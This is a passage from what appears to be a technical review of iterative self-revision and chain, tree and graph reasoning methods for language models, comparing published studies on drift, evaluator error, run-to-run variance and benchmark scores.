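Many drafts, unlike circle packings, have no exact score. Gideoni and colleagues also searched for scaffolds, which are programs that arrange several model calls to answer a question, as tree and graph prompting do. They scored each candidate by its accuracy on a small set of competition mathematics problems. The same scaffold can score differently from one test to the next, so a search that keeps the highest scorer will often keep a lucky one. The scaffolds that the automated methods selected lost more than ten percentage points on new problems, while a simple majority vote lost about five. All of these scaffolds did worse than the majority vote.

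When the researchers tested the selected scaffolds ten times instead of three, the apparent difference between ShinkaEvolve and best-of-n disappeared. A run of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 49% chance of beating a run of the best-of-n scaffold. They propose testing every candidate briefly and then retesting the best fifth more thoroughly, which they estimate costs half as much as testing all of them thoroughly. When they used this procedure and compared full score distributions instead of averages, best-of-n found a scaffold that did about as well as a majority vote over ten answers.

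## Consistency across repeated revisions

A search over drafts returns the best draft it has found, but someone who repeatedly asks a model to improve the same text usually ends up with the last version. Several researchers who kept every version from such a sequence found that a text can keep changing long after it has stopped improving, and that a text that has stopped changing isn't necessarily good.

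### Drift and turn-to-turn change

Drift compares a version's meaning vector, $V(t)$, with that of the first version. Turn-to-turn change, which Javaji and colleagues call volatility, applies the same formula to the version just before:

$$\text{Change}(t) = 1 - \frac{V(t-1)\cdot V(t)}{\|V(t-1)\|\,\|V(t)\|}$$

Small changes can add up to a large drift. If each revision rotates the vector by 5 degrees in the same direction, every turn-to-turn change is only $1 - \cos 5° \approx 0.004$, so the text appears finished. After 11 revisions, however, the vector has rotated 55 degrees and the drift is 0.43. If a model instead alternates between two versions, the change is large at every turn, but the drift never exceeds the distance between the two.

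### Twelve turns without the original task

Javaji and colleagues ran 12-turn conversations on 50 tasks in each of three areas, which were proposing scientific ideas, writing data-analysis code, and solving hard competition math problems. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B. From the second turn on, the model received only its previous output and one of five instructions. Three were vague ("improve it", "make it better", "refine it"), and two were specific to the area, such as to make an idea more novel or explain each step of a solution in more detail.

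#### Ideas

Javaji and colleagues say that all the models settle into small changes by the fifth turn. This fits Llama, whose average turn-to-turn change under "refine it" fell from 0.114 at turn 2 to 0.006 at turn 12, but not Claude under the novelty instruction, whose change was 0.242 at turn 2 and still 0.207 at turn 12.

One of Claude's runs gives a possible example of this movement. Given the keyword "ocean currents", Claude first proposed swarms of tiny sensors that follow and map currents. The sensors became engineered microbes at turn 2, and at turn 3 they became quantum-entangled organisms that form an ocean-wide mind. By turn 12, Claude was describing the ocean as the universe's unfinished autobiography. A Gemini model rated the idea's originality 6 out of 10 at the start and 9 from turn 3 on. Its feasibility rating fell from 5 to 1.

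Llama drifted much less, but this hardly improved its ideas. By turn 12, at most 8.4% of its two- and three-word phrases were new to the conversation. Under the novelty instruction, its final texts were more than 16 times as long as its first ones, so it was mostly repeating itself.

#### Code

Pass rates for code peaked early and then fell. Claude's first programs passed the tests on up to 90% of the tasks, but pass rates for the stronger models often dropped to nearly 0% by turn 4. Models that started lower also declined and did not recover. The programs also got longer, and under vague instructions Claude's programs grew to more than 40 times their original number of lines.

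Some programs still passed their tests after repeated revision. In one run with Llama, the code passed at 10 of the 12 turns, including the last. It failed at turn 5 because it used an undefined name and at turn 6 because of an unclosed string. But over the run, the Gemini judge's rating for whether the solution suited the size of the problem fell from 7 to 1, and its rating for readability fell from 8 to 2.

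#### Mathematics

In mathematics, by contrast, most of the newly correct solutions appeared between turns 8 and 12. Claude's accuracy rose from 32.4% to 45.2% over the conversation, and Llama's from 6.9% to 40.5%. Much of Llama's gain came from the instruction to explain each step in more detail, which raised its accuracy to about 82% at the last turn. None of the other four instructions raised it above about 44%.

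These gains deserve more caution than the code results, because unit tests checked the programs while a Gemini model graded the mathematics. The Gemini model received all 12 attempts and the correct answer in a single prompt. Llama's average score for sound reasoning was only 3.72 out of 10 at the end, so many of the answers counted as correct probably lacked a valid argument.

#### What the model could no longer see

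Leaving the task out of later prompts had different effects in the three areas. For ideas, the opening prompt asked for something feasible in 100 to 200 words. Later prompts did not repeat the word limit, which Llama's texts broke as they grew 16-fold. They mentioned feasibility only in the instruction to make the idea more practical and feasible.

The first prompt for code described the problem and, for some tasks, the surrounding code that the solution had to fit. Later prompts left this out, so a rewrite that renamed a variable or wrapped everything in a new class could be sensible code and still fail the tests. This probably explains part of the collapse, but Javaji and colleagues did not test a version that kept the task in the later prompts, so the size of the effect is unknown. Written solutions in mathematics usually repeat most of the problem, and asking for more detail tends to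 preserve that text, which may be why omitting the task did less damage there.

The collapse in code is evidence of a risk in loops that pass on only the latest output. It is weaker evidence about ordinary conversations, because most chatbots keep the user's original request in the context.

### Ten rounds on a scientific abstract

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, found almost the opposite pattern. They had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts from a machine-learning conference ten times each. They measured change by edit distance rather than by comparing vectors, counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn each version into the next and dividing by the length of the longer one. They counted an abstract as settled when two revisions in a row each changed the text by less than 2% and the word count by less than 3%.

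All 50 abstracts settled, after 2.4 revisions on average at the default temperature and 1.4 at temperature 0. The average size of an edit at the default temperature followed the curve

$$\Delta_t \approx 0.0585\,e^{-0.923t} + 0.0070$$

with $t = 0$ for the first revision. By this formula, the first revision changes about 6.5% of the text, the second 3.0% and the third 1.6%, and later ones level off near 0.7%.

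At the default temperature, the model returned 47 of the 50 abstracts unchanged at least once, but only 28 unchanged in the last round, so it altered at least 19 abstracts that it had earlier left alone. It did the same to four abstracts even at temperature 0, which fits the finding of Potatmitis and colleagues that a temperature of 0 doesn't make a model's output fully repeatable.

To test whether the abstracts had also improved, Wu and colleagues had Gemini 3.5 Flash compare the original, the first revision and the tenth for ten of the abstracts. It preferred the tenth every time and judged that all ten abstracts had kept their meaning. The final versions averaged 5 out of 5 for clarity, conciseness and style, compared with 4.0, 3.9 and 3.5 for the published originals. These results are encouraging, but they come from ten abstracts and a single model as judge, and that model may favor the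 same style of prose as the one that revised them. Wu and colleagues say that expert readers would provide a stronger test.

The model in this experiment received no more history than the models in the 12-turn conversations. Each call contained the title and the latest version of the abstract, without the original or any version in between. Missing history alone can't explain why one set of texts settled and the other deteriorated. But Wu and colleagues repeated the full requirements in every round, including an instruction to leave already optimal sentences unchanged, while Javaji and colleagues asked for an improvement every time, whether or not the text needed one. An abstract also contains nearly everything a model needs to edit it, while a program often doesn't state the problem it has to solve. GPT-5.5 is also much stronger than the other four models and started from polished text by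 human authors. No experiment has separated these explanations.

### Successive edits to longer documents

Gooding, Lopez-Rivilla and Grefenstette (2025), in *Writing as a testbed for open ended agents*, studied repeated edits to prose such as essays, memos and guides. Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each suggested edits to a document and applied five of them, then did the same with the revised document, for ten batches in total. After every batch, people compared the result with the original and rated how much better or worse it was.

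Claude carried out its edits most accurately but received the lowest ratings. It inserted far more text than the other two models, and its documents moved further from their original meaning. GPT-4o changed little at each step, and its ratings rose steadily. Across all three models, larger insertions were associated with lower ratings and larger deletions with higher ones. Human editors who worked on some of the same documents often suggested removing, replacing or rewriting material, but the models mostly suggested additions. A model that chooses its own edits will therefore tend to lengthen a document, even when readers want it shorter.

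To avoid repetition, Gooding and colleagues picked edits as unlike the earlier ones as possible, which probably caused more drift in this study than an ordinary loop would have.

#### Whether the content survives

Drift can improve a document or damage it, and measuring the distance from the original doesn't show which has happened. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, solved this problem by pairing every edit with its inverse. In one task, the model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, and a fresh session merges them back in date order. If the model makes no mistakes, the document returns to its original state, so any remaining difference is an error.

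Laban and colleagues ran ten such round trips, or 20 edits, with 19 models on documents from 52 professional fields. On average, the models lost half of the content by the end. The best three kept 80.9% (Gemini 3.1 Pro), 73.1% (Claude Opus 4.6) and 71.5% (GPT-5.4). But 17 of the 19 models returned Python code essentially intact.

Performance over the first two edits poorly predicted the final results. After two edits (one round trip), GPT-5 kept 91.5% of the content and Kimi K2.5 kept 91.1%. If each later round trip had lost the same proportion, they would have ended at about 41% and 39%. Losses slowed for both models, but much more for Kimi, so they ended at 48.3% and 64.1%.

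The study also shows that cosine drift can be low even when a revision introduces a serious error. The same is true of edit distance. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 barely alters a recipe's wording but ruins the dish. Laban and colleagues therefore wrote a separate scoring program for each type of document, which extracts items such as ingredients and quantities and compares them. General-purpose similarity measures, including a GPT-5.4 judge, captured at most a quarter of the variation in the resulting scores.

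### Settling without improving

For questions with a known answer, one can measure directly whether a revision helps. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* does this with information gain. At each stage, the model answers the same question in ten separate runs, and $p_k$ is the share of runs with the right answer after $k$ revisions. The gain from the $k$-th revision is

$$\Delta I_k = \log_2 \frac{p_k}{p_{k-1}}$$

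The gain is 0.26 bits if revision raises the share from 50% to 60%, and zero if the share stays the same. According to the paper, this is accuracy on a different scale, but it makes the separate revisions comparable.

On multiple-choice mathematics questions, the gain was close to zero for every revision after the first. When a model revised its own answers, even the first revision added nothing. The paper also compared revision with answering the question again, using five models and ten repeated runs. On this question set, revision was never significantly better, and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet it was significantly worse.

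On a second task, predicting a film review's star rating, revision made all five models less accurate. Part of the drop came from the instructions, which asked the model to agree or disagree with the earlier answer. A neutral prompt made the drop smaller but did not eliminate it. Crowdworkers without special expertise did better under the same instructions, raising their average accuracy on the mathematics questions from 83% to 88%. The earlier answers could therefore be improved, but the models mostly failed to improve them.

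Feedback doesn't always lead a model to change a text that has settled. Jiang and colleagues gave models a fixed text and told them exactly how many words to add or remove. Qwen3 30B's median change was zero for every request from cutting 10 words to adding 20. By Wu and colleagues' measure, such a text might count as settled even though it didn't meet the length request.

This matters for deciding when to stop revising. Wu and colleagues suggest ending the loop once the edits stay small for several rounds, which for abstracts would save seven or eight unnecessary calls. But in tests by Jiang and colleagues, several models asked for an exact word count were still turning failures into successes near the end of their eight rounds. With rules about which words must appear where, most gains came in the first few rounds. When a program can check the requirements, its results are a better guide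 to stopping than the size of the last edit.

### Keeping the best draft

Suppose a model writes four drafts, each a revision of the one before, and an evaluator scores them 6, 8, 5 and 7.

| Round | Score of the new draft | Score if the harness returns the last draft | Score if the harness returns the best draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| 4 | 7 | 7 | 8 |

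If $s_t$ is the score of draft $t$, the best score so far is

$$B_t = \max(B_{t-1}, s_t)$$

which can never fall. A harness can do this for an ordinary chain, since all it needs is a record of the earlier drafts. It should keep the earlier draft in a tie. In Llama's code run, the first and last programs both passed the tests, and the first was much easier to read.

The harness can also restart from the best draft. After the third draft scores 5, the next call revises the draft that scored 8. That draft now has two revisions, so the sequence becomes a tree. In the chain, the fourth call gained two points but only reached 7. Starting from the draft that scored 8, the same call would have matched the best result so far without gaining any points, although improving a good draft is usually harder than repairing a bad one. Restarting also removes the bad draft from the prompt, which matters because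 Cheng and colleagues found that wrong drafts in the context lower accuracy.

*Refine-n-Judge* (2025) compares a loop that accepts every revision with one where a judge must approve each one. Without the judge, the answers grew wordier and later versions were not consistently better than earlier ones, because the loop also kept revisions that made the answer worse. The results were better with the judge, but they cover only the first five answers because the judge had stopped most sequences by then.

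*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly revises a prompt. Its harness allows up to three repair attempts for each kind of rejected change, then restores the last known good version if they fail. When a change fixes some cases and breaks others, the harness collects the newly broken cases and asks for a repair that keeps the original fix.

Indirect evidence also suggests that feedback helps largely by protecting good drafts. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* tested a harness that told five models whether their first answers were right, without revealing the correct option. All five did better than when they revised unaided, and they kept at least 97% of their right answers. Correcting wrong answers was harder. Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B corrected about 17% of theirs, although picking at random from the three remaining options would have corrected a third.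 For these two models, most of the benefit came from leaving right answers alone, which a harness that keeps the best draft does automatically.

#### When the evaluator is wrong

If the highest-scoring draft is kept after each revision, the best score can't fall, but the quality of the kept draft can. Suppose each score is the draft's true quality plus an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. A draft of quality 7 then outscores a draft of quality 8 about 24% of the time. Averaging five independent scores for each draft cuts this to about 6%.

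Choosing the highest-scoring draft also inflates the score. If ten drafts all have a true quality of 7, the highest of their ten scores will average about 8.5, so the record appears to show steady progress when there is none. Keeping the highest-scoring draft is still worthwhile on average if the errors are random. When the drafts differ in true quality by about as much as the scores vary through error, roughly half of the winner's apparent lead is real.

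Errors that repeat are a bigger problem. If the evaluator prefers longer texts, the harness will tend to accept ever longer drafts and reject attempts to shorten them, whereas a chain might still return to a shorter draft. This risk is realistic when a model judges its own revisions, since Gooding and colleagues found that models were unreliable at picking out the edits that human readers would approve of. A harness that always restarts from the highest-scoring draft can also get stuck on one that is overrated. AB-MCTS makes this less likely by sometimes extending other drafts.

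In one of the mathematics runs that Javaji and colleagues print, a chain loses a good answer, and the evaluator would not have saved it. The problem comes down to joining any two numbers from 1 to $n$ that add up to a square, and finding the smallest $n$ that connects all the numbers. The answer is 14. With 13 numbers, 2, 7 and 9 are cut off from the rest, and 14 connects them because 2 + 14 = 16 and 11 + 14 = 25. Claude Sonnet 4 worked on the problem for 12 turns with the instruction to improve its solution.

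| Turns | Answer | Judge's score for logic, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | wrong | 7 |
| 3–5 | right | 6 |
| 6 | right | 4 |
| 7–11 | wrong | 5 |
| 12 | wrong | 3 |

Claude found the right threshold at turn 3 but went back to 15 at turn 7, so a chain that returns the last draft would give the wrong answer. A harness that keeps the draft with the highest logic score would also give the wrong answer, because the judge rated the first two attempts above all the correct ones. A short program that tests whether the numbers are connected would have kept the draft from turn 3.

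The ranking of ideas also depends on how the harness combines several scores. In the run about ocean currents, originality alone would rank the quantum-entangled organisms above the sensors. Besta and colleagues used a harmonic mean to score merged documents. Applied to originality and feasibility, this kind of average gives the sensors 5.5 and none of the later ideas more than 3.2.

### Variation between runs

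A procedure can reliably improve its drafts within a run and still produce a different final result each time. Potatmitis and colleagues measured this variation for chains, trees and graphs by running each method 30 times on six tasks with GPT-4.1 Nano. They rescaled each task's scores so that easy and hard tasks were comparable, calculated the variance between runs for each task, and averaged it across tasks. The table gives this run noise for six of the ten methods.

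| Method | Run noise |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3.91 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 2.71 |
| Self-consistency | 8.11 |
| Tree of Thoughts, breadth-first | 1.41 |
| Tree of Thoughts, depth-first | 1.76 |
| Graph of Thoughts | 1.86 |

Potatmitis and colleagues write that search amplifies the noise between runs, but in their own table the depth-first and breadth-first trees and the graph all vary less than a single chain. The depth-first tree's low variation is not a strength, because it had the lowest average score of all ten methods, close to zero on several tasks, and a method that nearly always fails will give similar scores each time. The breadth-first tree and the graph scored higher than the single chain and also varied less, which is better evidence that generating and comparing several candidates can make results more consistent.

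The evaluator clearly affected how much results varied between runs. On the Game of 24, Potamitis and colleagues replaced the model's own ratings of intermediate states with an exact check and left the search unchanged. Scores rose for all three search methods tested, and runs varied less. Clearer prompts and better answer-parsing code also raised scores, but the variation between runs stayed about the same. A larger model from the same family reduced the variation but did not eliminate it.

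These figures describe scores averaged over 50 or more problems, and two runs can reach the same total by solving different problems. When Potatmitis and colleagues broke down the variation in scores on individual problems, systematic differences between whole runs explained only 1.2% of it. Another 24.8% remained unexplained after they had accounted for the task, the method, the problem and the amount of text generated. They leave variation within single problems to future work, though it matters most to someone revising a single document.

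### The missing measurements for trees and graphs

No published study appears to have measured drift or turn-to-turn change for a tree or a graph of drafts. Potamitis and colleagues compared only the final results of their reruns. The four studies of repeated revision all used loops with a single current version, so they provide little evidence of how backtracking or merging affects a text over ten rounds.

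Such a study would first have to decide what counts as the previous version. In a chain there is only one candidate. In a tree, it could be the draft that the model revised or the draft that the harness would have returned a round earlier. If a harness makes small edits on one branch for 20 rounds before a draft on another branch scores higher, every revision is close to its parent, but a user who asks for the best version after each round receives a very different text in round 21. Keeping the best draft therefore makes the returned text stable for long periods but allows sudden jumps between them. In a graph, a merged draft has several parents and may be close to one but far from the others.

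The comparison would also need to separate the effects of storing drafts, restarting from them and merging them. It could give the same first drafts and token budget to four methods: a chain that returns its last draft, the same chain returning its best draft, a tree that restarts from earlier drafts, and a graph that can also merge them. Every prompt should include the original task, since otherwise a lost requirement could be mistaken for an effect of the structure.

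Each method would need many runs per document, perhaps the 30 that Potatmitis and colleagues used. The evaluator that selects the drafts should not also judge the results, because a method will look good to the evaluator it has optimised for. For documents with facts and figures, a check on individual items, like the one Laban and colleagues wrote for recipes, would catch small but serious errors that vector distances miss.

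## Direct comparisons of chains, trees and graphs

Most comparisons of chains, trees and graphs use questions with a known answer, so each method builds one solution instead of revising a draft. A fair test would give every method the same model, problems and scoring, and about the same amount of computation. None of the studies below meets all these conditions for a tree or graph run by a harness, and some of their rankings change after correction for differences in scoring or computation.

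### A graph that the model draws itself

*Reasoning Topology Matters* (Huang, 2026) compared a chain and a tree with a new graph method, Network-of-Thought. In this method, the model draws a graph for each problem and the harness chooses which part to work on next, whereas in Graph of Thoughts a person writes the plan in advance.

Every node is a statement of one of four types: a fact from the problem, a constraint such as a logical rule, a subgoal, or a conclusion. Each node also has a confidence between 0 and 1. Edges have types too, which mark whether one statement depends on, supports, derives or contradicts another.

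1. The model reads the problem and writes a first graph in a single call.
2. The harness repairs the graph. It caps every confidence at 0.5, because the model tends to rate its own nodes close to 1 before it has done any work. It also adds a conclusion if there is none and connects any separate pieces.
3. The harness scores every unresolved node and picks the highest.
4. The model receives the whole graph and expands that node, returning a new confidence and any new nodes and edges.
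5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat at least three times, until every conclusion has a confidence above 0.8. The harness gives up after 20 expansions, or when the confidences have almost stopped changing.
6. The harness traces a path back from the conclusion to the facts, and the model writes the answer from that path.

The score for a node $v$ is

$$\text{score}(v) = 0.4\,(1 - c_v) + 0.4\,d_v + 0.2\,k_v$$

where $c_v$ is the confidence and $d_v$ is the share of the unresolved nodes after $v$ that resolving it would unblock. The last term, $k_v$, is 1 if a "contradicts" edge touches the node and 0 otherwise. A subgoal with a confidence of 0.4 that alone holds up the conclusion scores 0.64. The conclusion itself, with the same confidence and nothing after it, scores 0.24, so the model works on the subgoal first.

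One test question asks for a screenwriter who worked on "Evolution" and also co-wrote a film starring Nicolas Cage and Téa Leoni. The graph has one line of facts about David Weissman's credits and another about the film, "The Family Man". Both lines lead to the same subgoal, which leads to the answer, Weissman. The chain and the tree also answered Weissman.

### How the scoring changes the ranking

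Huang ran the three methods on 200 GSM8K problems, 100 Game of 24 puzzles, 300 HotpotQA questions and 300 ProofWriter questions. In ProofWriter, the model receives a list of facts and rules and must say whether a statement is true, false or unknown. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when a program scored every method by comparing answers with the key or evaluating the arithmetic.

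| Model | Task | Chain | Tree | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GSM8K | 89.5 | 69.5 | 82.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Game of 24 | 58.0 | 11.0 | 75.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | HotpotQA | 86.3 | 72.3 | 73.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | ProofWriter | 43.3 | 51.7 | 49.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | GSM8K | 91.0 | 76.5 | 91.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Game of 24 | 48.0 | 59.0 | 61.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | HotpotQA | 68.0 | 73.0 | 73.3 |
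| Llama 3.3 70B | ProofWriter | 79.7 | 61.7 | 57.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | GSM8K | 82.0 | 63.5 | 91.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Game of 24 | 48.0 | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | HotpotQA | 72.3 | 73.7 | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | ProofWriter | 76.3 | 70.7 | 65.0 |

The graph comes first in six rows, the chain in five and the tree in one. Some leads are tiny, such as on GSM8K with Llama, where the graph beat the chain by one problem.

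Huang's main table compares the three methods less fairly. A program checks the answers from all three, but only the graph's failed answers get a second check, in which GPT-4o-mini judges whether they mean the same as the correct answer. This second check can only raise the graph's score. In that table, the graph leads the chain on HotpotQA by 91.0% to 86.3%. When GPT-4o-mini also checked the chain's and the tree's failed answers, the chain reached 95.7%, the graph 91.0% and the tree 88.0%, so the graph trailed the chain by 4.7 points.

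A judge makes sense for HotpotQA, where a right answer can take several forms and the graph's answers were the wordiest, but less so for the Game of 24, where an expression either equals 24 or doesn't. The judge raised the graph's Game of 24 score from 75% to 86%, so it accepted 11 answers that had failed the arithmetic check. On GSM8K, it raised the graph's score from 82% to 85%, still below the chain's 89.5%. Huang gives judged scores for the chain and the tree only with GPT-4o-mini, so the graph's lead on HotpotQA with the two larger models is uncertain.

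The graph's three-point lead over the tree on HotpotQA may also be noise. In a separate test of how the harness should pick the next node, the graph scored between 88.0% and 88.7%, about the same as the tree, and picking nodes at random did as well as using the formula. On ProofWriter with Llama, what appear to be three runs with the same settings scored 57.7%, 54.7% and 52.7%. Huang says the test is large enough to detect differences of five points or more.

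### What the extra calls cost

The chain used one call per problem, the tree used 29, and the graph used 12 on average, ranging from 3 to 22. The table gives the average number of tokens per problem with GPT-4o-mini.

| Task | Chain | Tree | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 490 | 6,347 | 7,748 |
| Game of 24 | 1,161 | 6,352 | 16,004 |
| HotpotQA | 1,537 | 44,298 | 15,254 |
| ProofWriter | 562 | 9,043 | 27,096 |

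On GSM8K, the graph used about 16 times as many tokens as the chain and was less accurate. On HotpotQA, each of the tree's 29 calls used about as many tokens as the chain's only call, probably because every prompt repeated the supporting passages.

Huang did not test self-consistency or best-of-n, so it is unknown how well independent chains would have done with the same number of tokens. On the Game of 24, the graph used about as many tokens as 14 chains. A single chain solved 58% of the puzzles, and a program can pick out a correct solution if any of the 14 chains contains one, so best-of-14 might well have beaten the graph's 75%.

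### How much of a graph the graphs were

A graph can do something a tree can't only when a node has more than one parent, which was true of 8% to 28% of the nodes, depending on the task. On HotpotQA, the graphs averaged 4.9 nodes and 4.2 edges, whereas a tree with as many nodes would have 3.9 edges. On ProofWriter, Huang describes the graphs as tree-like, and 70% of the runs hit the limit of 20 expansions without reaching a confident conclusion.

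Huang had hoped that GPT-4o-mini would propose a hypothesis, test it and return to revise it. The prompts allowed this but did not instruct the model to do it, and none of the 900 graphs contained a loop. The method therefore tests whether a graph helps to build an answer, but provides no evidence about revising one.

The model can also reach a correct answer that doesn't come from the graph. For the numbers 2, 8, 9 and 13, the printed graph adds 8 and 2 to get 10, adds 9 to get 19, subtracts 13 to get 6, and then combines 6 with 24, which isn't one of the numbers. The final answer, (13 − 9) × (8 − 2), is nevertheless correct. It must have come from the last call, whose prompt includes an instruction to check that the expression equals 24.

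Larger graphs were no better connected. When Huang had the model break down the Collatz conjecture, a statement about number sequences, into seven subtasks, it produced 800 nodes, 484 of which had no edges.

### The Game of 24 at 11% and at 74%

Tree of Thoughts solved 74% of the puzzles in Yao and colleagues' 2023 tests and 11% in Huang's, which followed the same test protocol. The two implementations used the same tree depth but differed in most other ways.

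| | Yao and colleagues | Huang |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4 | GPT-4o-mini |
| Breadth | 5 states kept per level | branching factor of 3 |
| Depth | 3 | 3 |
| Temperature | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Prompts | written for the puzzle, with three verdicts on each state | not printed for the tree |
| Final answer | a separate call writes out the full expression | a bare "24" counts as wrong |
| Chain's score | 4% | 58% |
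| Tree's score | 74% | 11% |

The model matters a great deal, since the same harness reached 59% with Llama 3.3 70B. But GPT-4o-mini was better at the puzzle than Llama when both used a chain, so poor arithmetic can't be the whole explanation. The answer check probably accounts for much of the rest. Huang found that an earlier version of the scoring program accepted a reply of "24", because it equals the target, and corrected the program. A tree may now find the right three equations and still fail if its last reply is only the result. Huang does not report how many of the tree's 89 failures happened this way.

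Breadth and temperature may have contributed to the score of 11%, since three candidates cover few of the 36 possible first equations, especially at a low temperature. But Yao and colleagues still solved 45% of the puzzles when they kept only one state per level, so a narrow search alone is unlikely to explain the low score.

The chain's score rose from 4% to 58%. The 2023 chain consisted of three equations, while some of the 2026 chains contained up to 200 numbered attempts, so these chains also involved search, within a single reply.

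Huang's examples are another reason for caution. The puzzle with 2, 8, 9 and 13 is one of four that all three methods supposedly solved, but the tree's listed answer is just the number 24, and the chain's, (8 × 2) + (13 − 9), equals 20.

Tang and Wu (2025), in *Chain or tree?*, score this puzzle differently again. They count a result as correct if it includes an equation that obeys the rules, so a reply containing several attempts could pass. Yang, Lian and Li (2025), in *Multi-chain Graph Refinement and Selection for Reliable Reasoning in Large Language Models*, give Tree of Thoughts 74.0% on 95 puzzles and state that all their experiments used the small model Mistral-7B. Their 5.3% for Graph of Thoughts matches five of the 95 puzzles, but no whole number of puzzles gives 74.0%. The Tree of Thoughts figure is probably the GPT-4 result from 2023, in which case the table compares methods across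 different models.

### A tree inside one reply

One way to equalise the number of calls is to ask for each structure within a single reply. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2025) did this in *StyleBench* with 15 open-weight models of up to 120 billion parameters, on GSM8K, competition mathematics (AIME), the Game of 24, logic questions and common-sense questions. The tree prompt instructed the model to explore several branches and take a vote, while the Algorithm-of-Thoughts prompt instructed it to try paths and backtrack. Two other prompts called for very short notes instead of full sentences. Every prompt got one reply at a temperature of 0.

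The branching prompts helped mainly on AIME and the Game of 24, and only with models above 15 billion parameters. On GSM8K, the plain chain did best for models of every size. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in *Position* (2026), an argument for using graphs with language models, that trees outperform chains on arithmetic. It agrees with Huang, whose tree scored at least 14 points lower than the chain on GSM8K with all three models.

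Qwen-7B, the only model with a full table in the main text, averaged 50.2% over the five tasks with chain-of-thought, 47.8% with tree-of-thought and 54.0% with Chain-of-Draft, one of the short-note prompts. The averages for groups of models should be read with caution, because in the text small and medium models score about 6% or lower on the common-sense questions, while in the table this 7-billion-parameter model scores between 73% and 81%.

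Guo and colleagues also trained Qwen-7B to choose a style for each problem. With ordinary fine-tuning, it averaged 53.3%, slightly worse than using Chain-of-Draft every time. With reinforcement learning, it reached 58.8%, though that training rewarded correct answers, so it may have improved the model's problem-solving as well as its choice of style.

These results provide little evidence about tree search run by a harness, because in this setup failed branches stay in the context and the model has to generate, judge and select branches in a single chain of text.

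### Trees and graphs that look up facts

*Grounding LLM Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs* (Amayuelas, Sain and colleagues, 2025) compared a chain, a tree and a graph of thoughts, using Llama 3.1 models of three sizes. After each thought, the model looked up related entries in a knowledge graph and added them to its context. A knowledge graph is a database of entities and the relations between them, such as which drug treats which disease. The tree and the graph of thoughts kept three states per step and generated three continuations from each. The graph of thoughts could also merge two chains, using a prompt that asked the model to identify errors in both and write the next thought.

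The evaluator either compared the candidates in one prompt or gave each chain a separate score between 0 and 1. The researchers ran the graph on only two question sets because of its cost. The table gives the results for those two sets when the model chose its own look-ups. The figures measure how much of the correct answer's wording appears, in order, in the model's answer.

| Questions and model | Chain | Tree, comparing | Graph, comparing | Tree, scoring | Graph, scoring |
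|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare, 8B | 16.8 | 28.7 | 29.1 | 28.9 | 29.1 |
| Healthcare, 70B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.7 | 38.5 | 30.9 |
| Healthcare, 405B | 28.4 | 46.9 | 47.6 | 47.5 | 43.5 |
| Biology, 8B | 20.2 | 42.3 | 40.4 | 43.8 | 33.3 |
| Biology, 70B | 50.0 | 64.5 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 56.6 |
| Biology, 405B | 41.4 | 70.3 | 71.5 | 70.3 | 48.1 |

The tree clearly beat the chain, but it also used more resources. All the methods ran for ten steps, which gives the chain ten thoughts. The tree keeps three states and generates three continuations of each, so it can produce up to 84 thoughts, plus the evaluator's calls. Every thought brings a new look-up, so the tree collected far more facts. The chain might have narrowed the gap with more steps, since accuracy kept improving with the number of steps when the model chose its own look-ups. The gain from one branch to two was larger than any later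 gain from more branches.

Merging branches gave almost no benefit. When the evaluator compared candidates, the graph was ahead of the tree in five of the six rows, by at most 1.2 points. When it scored them separately, the graph fell behind in five rows, by up to 22 points. Amayuelas and colleagues report that the models struggled to combine facts from different branches. The evaluator may have rejected bad merges more easily when it compared candidates side by side than when it scored them separately.

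They also tried a refinement loop and dropped it after initial tests, because it improved results only marginally and took much more computation.

### Untrained trees against trained chains

In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, the newest of these comparisons, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) use a tree as a baseline for a different method. They trained four models of 2 to 4 billion parameters to write a solution as a small program-like graph, which ordinary code then executes. The model writes this graph in one reply, so the method does not merge attempts. The table gives average accuracy over the four models, in percent.

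| Task | Tree, no training | Chain, fine-tuned | Executable graph, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K with redefined operators | 4 | 24 | 35 |
| Generated arithmetic problems (iGSM) | 32 | 49 | 59 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 51 | 40 | 19 |
| Science proofs | 6 | 4 | 13 |
| ProofWriter | 15 | 48 | 61 |

The tree used roughly 2,000 to 7,000 tokens per problem, and the fine-tuned chains used about 110 to 870. But the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of structure, because the chains were trained on examples of each task and the tree was not. The table also omits a plain chain-of-thought prompt without training. The proof tasks require the model to reproduce the whole reference proof, which favours methods that have seen the format.

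On MATH, the exception, training Qwen3-4B to reason in a single chain worked better than tree search without that training. The chain trained with reinforcement learning solved 85% of the problems at 795 tokens each, while the tree solved 76% at 5,213. Senatorov and colleagues found signs that MATH problems were in the pretraining data of all four models, so some of these answers may be memorized.

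In the first row, the researchers gave +, −, × and ÷ new meanings in every problem, and the tree's accuracy fell to between 0% and 12%. This suggests that the tree does poorly when the model can't rely on memory. An evaluator that is the same model would probably also read + as ordinary addition and so miss the error.

### Correcting and merging several chains

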